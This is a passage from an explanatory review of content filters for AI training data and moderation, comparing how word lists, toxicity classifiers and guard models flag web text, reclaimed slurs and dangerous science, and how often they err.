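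A developer can't grant exemptions in the same way when the knowledge is missing from the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies could keep the removed knowledge in a separate database and let the model retrieve it only for trusted users.

### Who decides which science is too risky

Filtering assumes that a developer can tell which science is too dangerous to share. O'Brien and colleagues say they used an existing test rather than trying to settle where the boundary should be. Anthropic moved its boundary a long way within weeks of releasing Fable 5.

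The evidence about the models themselves is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes Anthropic as saying it added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out the danger. That is a reasonable basis for caution, but much weaker than evidence that the model would help an amateur build a weapon. Outsiders can't easily check such decisions either, because publishing exactly what a filter blocks might itself be dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the text they had removed.

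### The price of a miss

When a toxicity filter misses an insult, someone gets hurt, and a moderator can delete the comment later. Nobody can take back instructions for a weapon. A simple calculation shows how this should affect the threshold. Let M be the cost of missing a harmful text and F the cost of blocking a harmless one. If a text has probability p of being harmful, blocking it is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, so the best threshold is

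threshold = F / (F + M)

If wrongly removing harmless text is as bad as missing harmful text, the threshold is 0.5. Researchers who use Perspective with a threshold of 0.7 are in effect treating a wrongly blocked comment as more than twice as bad as a missed toxic one. The threshold of 0.0105 in *Deep Ignorance* implies that missing a dangerous document is about 94 times as bad as removing a harmless one. These figures are only illustrative, since neither classifier's scores are exact probabilities, and O'Brien and colleagues did not choose their threshold this way.

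A filter doesn't have to catch every dangerous answer to be useful, because one missed answer is rarely enough to build a weapon. This weakens the case for blocking whole subjects, even though the formula seems to justify blocking almost anything if a miss could kill millions of people. Anthropic did roughly that with Fable 5. Sharma and colleagues argue that an amateur would need reliable, detailed help with most of a long process. In their simplified model of a 50-step process, someone with a 95% chance of completing each step has about an 8% chance of finishing. If the filter lowers the chance for each step to 77%, the chance of finishing falls to about 0.0002%. Real steps aren't independent, and people can correct their mistakes, so the true benefit could be much smaller.

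F can also be large. A student whose homework question is blocked loses a few minutes, while blocking vaccine research for months could lead to deaths. Both count as one refusal in a refusal rate, and none of the developers' published figures measure how much research their filters have delayed.

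## Audits that run several filters on the same text

Most published error rates come from tests of a single filter, and each test uses different text, so the rates are hard to compare. A classifier that flags 2% of news comments isn't necessarily more lenient than a word list that flags 8% of web pages. Three recent audits ran several filters on the same text. Two used web pages like those in training sets, and one used social media posts containing slurs.

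### Seven filters and 128,000 names

Stranisci and Hardmeier first read 55 technical reports to see how developers describe their filters, and found that openness rose and then fell. The makers of early models such as BERT used sources they trusted and did not filter for harm. After researchers criticised web-scale training data in 2021, some developers built specific filters and published their methods. Many recent reports contain only a general statement. Google, for example, wrote that it had filtered the training text for its Gemma models to "reduce the risk of unwanted or unsafe utterances", using rules and classifiers that it did not name. Nobody outside Google can tell from this whether the filters would have removed a page about same-sex marriage.

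Outsiders can't test a filter that a company keeps private, so Stranisci and Hardmeier assembled seven filters that they could run. They took five samples of about 103,000 English pages from the August 2024 edition of Common Crawl. A program found people's names on these pages and looked them up in Wikidata, a public database that records details such as gender, birthplace and occupation. The samples had an average of 128,000 mentions, and 79% were of men.

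The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter would have removed. The category "post-colonial" includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase, a list of hate terms | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
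| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, used for The Pile | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality classifier trained on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier trained on pages linked on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that the word lists and toxicity classifiers systematically make women less visible in training text. The direction is fairly consistent, but some gaps are tiny. Perspective's figures are 0.13% for Western women and 0.11% for the other groups, a difference of about four mentions per sample.

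Shutterstock's list would lower women's share of all mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%. The quality classifiers would remove far more text and have the opposite effect. The one trained on pages linked on Reddit would raise women's share to 24.7%, even though it would remove about eight times as many mentions of women as Shutterstock's list. A developer who used both would end up with much less text about women, though women would make up a larger share of the mentions that remained.

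Part of the loss in mentions of women comes from pornography. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed, but it isn't among the five most common occupations of Western women in the full samples. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such text isn't necessarily bad.

Other removals look like mistakes. The terms that most often triggered Shutterstock's list included "dick", which is also a man's first name, and the sentences tested had been chosen because they name people. The Hatebase list often matched "married to", so it would remove many wedding announcements.

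The percentages also depend on how the researchers set up the filters. They applied the word lists to single sentences, whereas C4's rule deletes the whole page, along with every other name on it. So the 2% to 4% for Shutterstock's list probably understates what the list removes in practice. A different cut-off would raise or lower the quality classifiers' figures.

### Quality filters keep most of the flagged text

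Stranisci and Hardmeier checked how many of the sentences flagged by a word list or toxicity classifier would survive quality filtering. The result bears on whether developers can rely on a strict quality classifier to remove abuse along with the junk.

| Trusted source | All sentences kept | Flagged sentences kept |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 85% | 90.5% |
| Pages linked on Reddit | 55% | 69.3% |

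The flagged sentences were more likely to survive than the average sentence. If 3% of the original sentences were flagged, about 3.8% would be flagged after filtering with the Reddit-based classifier (3% × 69.3 / 55). This shows that a quality classifier can't replace a filter for harm, though it doesn't prove that the text became more abusive, because many flagged sentences are harmless.

The toxicity classifiers didn't agree on what to remove either. Perspective flagged only 459 sentences, and profanity-check also flagged 90% of those. But profanity-check flagged only 36% of the 2,649 sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged, so a developer who switched between those two would remove a largely different set of sentences.

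All these results concern people famous enough to be in Wikidata, which has more entries for men and Westerners. A page by an unknown woman about her own life would probably not count as a mention of a woman.

### Guard models and a list from 2012

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, added guard models to the comparison. They ran four filters and three guard models on sentences that mention people's gender or where they come from, taken from the same edition of Common Crawl. The filters were the Shutterstock and Hatebase lists, Dolma's classifier, and HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The guard models were Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge.

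Shutterstock's list of rude words, made for a photo search box, had a kappa of 0.249 with Meta's Llama Guard 3, 0.498 with MD-Judge and 0.504 with Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. The other filters agreed only weakly with these guard models. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard had a kappa of 0.301 with each other, so Shutterstock's list agreed with Qwen3Guard more than Llama Guard 3 did.

Stranisci and colleagues take the agreement between the guard models and Shutterstock's list as evidence that the guards' decisions are closely tied to particular words. That is possible, but the list mostly finds sexual text, which guard models are also meant to detect, so the two could agree even if the guards classify text by its meaning. One test would be to take sentences that a guard flags, replace only the listed words with polite equivalents, and see whether the guard still flags them.

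Llama Guard 3 differed from the other guards partly because it often flagged text for copyright or privacy reasons. Stranisci and colleagues attribute its categories to Meta's usage policy, although nearly all of them come from MLCommons.

### How often filters flag transgender people

The audit's main result concerns groups. The table shows the percentage of sentences mentioning each group that each system flagged.

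| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock's list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

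According to the paper's methods section, the researchers calculated these rates only on 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. The rates therefore don't mean that Shutterstock's list removes three quarters of all web sentences about transgender people.

The flag rates don't quite fit that description. If every sentence had at least one flag, the four filters' rates for each group would add up to at least 100%. For cisgender mentions they add up to 77%, so the set must include some sentences that no filter flagged. The set is still very different from ordinary web text. Shutterstock's list flagged about half of its sentences about men, compared with around 2% of the mentions of men in the seven-filter test.

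Examining only sentences that at least one filter flagged can create a gap between groups where none exists. Suppose Shutterstock's list flags 3% of all sentences about transgender people and 3% of those about cisgender people. A toxicity classifier flags another 1% of the sentences about transgender people and another 3% of those about cisgender people. Among the flagged sentences, the list flagged 75% of those about transgender people (3 of 4) but 50% of those about cisgender people (3 of 6). The list looks biased even though it flagged both groups at the same rate. Guard models that tend to flag the same sentences as the list would show a similar gap.

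The selection may not explain the whole gap. The seven-filter test, which did not select flagged text, found a gap in the same direction for women. The C4 audit also found that Shutterstock's list deleted pages with words for sexual orientation at unusually high rates. But neither study measured transgender mentions in ordinary web text, so these figures can't be used to estimate how much text with such mentions the filters would remove. Some of the flagged sentences may also come from pornographic sites, which use words for gender as search labels.

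The results were most extreme for sentences that mention Central Americans. Shutterstock's list flagged 99.3% of them, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama Guard 3 95.9%. Stranisci and colleagues describe this as the erasure of a marginalised group. But Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1% of the same sentences, and a list of rude words seems unlikely to flag almost every sentence in an ordinary mixture of news, travel and family pages.

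A few repeated pages could explain the figure. The researchers linked people's names to their countries of birth, so a site that lists hundreds of videos by one performer born in Central America could have supplied most of the sentences. The paper doesn't give the number of sentences or pages for Central America, or mention removing duplicates. Its margins of error for the flag rates also assume that every sentence is independent, which would be wrong if 200 of them came from one website. Checking the data might settle the question quickly, but until someone does, the figure isn't good evidence about Central Americans in general.

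### Would people keep the flagged text?

Stranisci and colleagues also had two annotators read 500 of the sentences. The annotators would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guards flagged. In one of the clearest mistakes, Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence explaining how doctors scrape a wart to examine it, and Qwen3Guard labeled the same sentence "controversial" in the category of unethical acts.

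The annotators, linguistics students interning with the research team, agreed on 85% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.46. Their reasons suggest that other people might have decided differently. One annotator wanted to keep an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad because some sex workers could feel unrepresented without it, but the team's examples of text to remove include a similar advertisement for webcam performers. Many developers would delete both as spam.

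The choice of sentences matters even more than the choice of annotators. The team deliberately included extra sentences on which filters and guards disagreed, and a sentence that only one kind of system flags is more likely to be harmless. In an invented example, people would keep 60% of sentences that both kinds flag and 95% of those that only one flags. They would keep about 78% of flagged text if the two groups of sentences were equally common on the web, but about 92% in a sample where nine out of ten flagged sentences were flagged by only one kind.

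So the finding that people would keep 88.5% applies to these 500 sentences, and the figure for all flagged text is probably lower. It could still be high, because harmful text is so rare on the web.

### Reclaimed slurs as a test

Reclaimed slurs are a useful test because a filter that reacts only to words must treat friendly and hostile uses alike. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 posts, 100 each for the n-word, the b-word, and the f-word used against gay people. They recruited 21 annotators from the targeted communities through groups such as Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML. The annotators had to assume that each post's author belonged to the targeted group, then decide whether the use was reclaimed.

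Chance and Chang gave these posts to four general chatbot models, four moderation tools and Perspective, and compared their answers with the annotators' majority vote. The table also shows the annotators' agreement with one another, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is like kappa but works for more than two people.

| Slur | Agreement among annotators (alpha) | Systems' agreement with the majority (kappa) |
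|---|---|---|
| b-word | 0.21 | Highest of the three |
| f-word | 0.10 | Positive for some systems, negative for others |
| n-word | −0.03 | Nearly all negative; the best is 0.04 |

Chance and Chang conclude that every system fails, most of all on language reclaimed by Black people. The annotators' disagreement weakens this conclusion. For the n-word, they agreed no better than chance about which uses were reclaimed, so the majority vote could easily have gone the other way with different annotators. Another member of the same community might also agree with the majority vote little better than chance.

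The disagreement is itself a finding. Chance and colleagues designed their study to challenge the idea that a community has one view of its slurs, and their interviews suggest that people's answers depend on personal history. Recruiting annotators from the affected group is one possible remedy for bad labels, but the annotators here knew the language well and still disagreed about it.

Perspective's results are easier to interpret because they don't rely on a majority vote. The annotators said whether they would want a system to report each post as hate speech, first supposing that the author belonged to the group and then that the author didn't. Chance and colleagues measured the average distance between Perspective's score for attacks on identity and the share of annotators who wanted the post reported. For the n-word, the distance was 0.42 for supposed insiders and 0.14 for supposed outsiders,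 so Perspective scored these posts roughly as the annotators judged them when they supposed the author wasn't Black. It gave none of the 100 posts a score below 0.40.

For the f-word, the two distances were almost the same (0.31 and 0.30). Some of those errors did not involve reclaiming a slur. For example, Perspective gave a high score to a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once because the author used the British slang word for them.

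### WildGuard flags every reclaimed use

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of a slur, and nearly every hostile use, as a harmful request. It seems to have responded to the slurs themselves. Llama Guard 3 also flagged many reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word, nearly always as hate, although its written definition of hate covers only text that demeans people.

The makers of both tools trained them to check conversations with chatbots, where a user who types a slur may be asking for abusive text, but here the tools were judging social media posts, which aren't requests. Their input also didn't include the annotators' assumption that the author was an insider. Chance and Chang warn against concluding that the tools fail at their intended work, but the result should worry the operators of a forum who plan to replace Perspective with one of them.

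The general models did little better. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, according to the majority vote, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system beat that, and only after Chance and Chang put definitions in the prompt. OpenAI's moderation endpoint returns scores and can't follow such a prompt, so the answers attributed to it probably came from an OpenAI chat model running with moderation switched on. That would explain why they resembled GPT-4o's.

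### What definitions in the prompt changed

The longer prompt defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory" and told the models to assume that the author belonged to the group, which the shorter prompt had not mentioned. Results improved for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but got worse for Llama 3 and WildChat. Some of the improvement may have come from asking the models the same question the annotators had answered, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of the definitions.

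The models' explanations changed more consistently, and began to repeat the prompt's vocabulary whichever label the models assigned. The word "reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became one of the most characteristic words in explanations of why a use was hostile. With the shorter prompt, the explanations had more often cited something in the post, such as laughing emojis.

After Chance and Chang added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation, its F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest improvement of any system. The scores it assigned to reclaimed uses fell by an average of 0.13, but its scores for hostile uses also fell, by 0.06. With a threshold of 0.5, a friendly post whose score fell from 0.60 to 0.47 would now pass, but so would a hostile post whose score fell from 0.55 to 0.49.

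For the n-word, the drops were almost equal (0.15 for reclaimed uses and 0.13 for hostile ones). ShieldGemma had mostly become more lenient, which improves the score on a test where most uses are friendly. On a forum where most uses of the slur are attacks, the same sentence in the policy could do more harm than good, and an owner who tested it only on friendly posts wouldn't notice.

### What the audits jointly support

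The best-supported conclusion is that filters with the same stated purpose remove different text. Dolma's classifier and profanity-check mostly flag different sentences, and Llama Guard 3 often disagrees with Qwen3Guard. In the slur test, Chance and Chang found larger differences between individual products than between moderation tools and general chatbots as groups. A developer who reports only that "harmful content" was removed therefore omits the most important detail, which is the filter used.

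The audits also suggest that many filters respond to words more than to what people mean by them. The evidence is strong for the word lists, which can only match words, and for WildGuard on these slurs, but it is weaker for guard models in general.

The evidence that filters remove mentions of some groups more than others is mixed. In ordinary web text, word lists and toxicity classifiers remove a slightly disproportionate share of mentions of women, but quality classifiers do the opposite. The larger gaps for transgender people come from text selected in a way that could exaggerate them. The two audits of web text also aren't independent, since they share two authors, an edition of Common Crawl and three filters.

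None of the three studies trained a language model on the filtered text, so they can't show whether these removals change what a chatbot writes. They also don't measure how often each filter is wrong in ordinary use. Measuring this for web text would take fairly little work. If several people judged 500 sentences drawn at random from everything a filter flags, with repeated pages removed, they could estimate the share flagged wrongly to within about four or five percentage points.

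### Harmful text that filters miss

A fair audit also has to count the harmful text that filters miss. Stranisci and colleagues gave their guard models 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged. MD-Judge put 2,948 of them in its category for toxic and demeaning text, the kind of harm that most of the filters are meant to catch. But nobody checked those sentences by hand, and the students disagreed with most of the guards' other flags. If the guards are unreliable when they flag transgender people, an audit can't assume they are reliable when they flag text that the filters missed.

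Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Towards Safer Pretraining*. They sampled a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb and used GPT-4o to separate pages that promote harm from pages that only discuss it, such as news reports and medical advice. The table shows the share of pages that promote harm.

| Collection | All types of harm | Sexual | Self-harm, including extreme dieting |
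|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, unfiltered | 4.1% | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 0.9% | 1.6% |

FineWeb contained almost as large a share of harmful pages as the unfiltered web. Its address blocklist is aimed mainly at pornography, and the share of sexual pages fell by more than half. But the share of pages promoting self-harm rose, perhaps because FineWeb's other filters removed many shopping sites and left a larger proportion of pages about health, including harmful pages.

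On 491 pages that two experts had labelled, GPT-4o found 79% of the harmful pages, and 87% of the pages it flagged were harmful. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged up to about 6% of the harmless pages. Many of those were difficult cases, so its error rate on ordinary pages must be lower. But if it wrongly flagged even 1% of harmless pages in C4, those errors would make up nearly half of the pages it labelled harmful there.

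Perspective found only 51% of the harmful pages among the same 491. The test was unfair to Perspective, which Jigsaw didn't design to detect misinformation or advice on crime. Mendu and colleagues also compared Perspective with Llama Guard 3 on OpenAI's public test set, which is closer to what both tools are for.

| Tool | Harmful texts missed | Harmless share of everything flagged |
|---|---|---|
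| Perspective | 45% | 18% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 19% | 44% |

Both tools have an F1 score of 0.66, but they are not interchangeable. One misses more than twice as much harm, and almost half of the other's flags are wrong.

Hate speech without slurs is especially hard to detect. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial services on ToxiGen, a partly machine-written set of demeaning and harmless statements about minorities. Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless statements but missed 75% of the hateful ones. Microsoft's service missed 64% and Amazon's 52%. The paper reports that OpenAI's missed 33%, but the accuracy given beside that figure implies about 54%, so one of the two reported figures must be wrong. The tests were run in 2024, before OpenAI introduced its current moderation model.

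*Safety-Flag* (2026) gives an example of a harmful statement that contains no rude words: "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools." OLMo 2, a general model that raised few false alarms, let it through. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the study's harmful examples and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, although the guard models tested, including these two, raised fewer false alarms than general models did on average.

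Making a filter stricter doesn't necessarily solve this. Google's commercial service was one of the strictest that Hartmann and colleagues tested. It flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.
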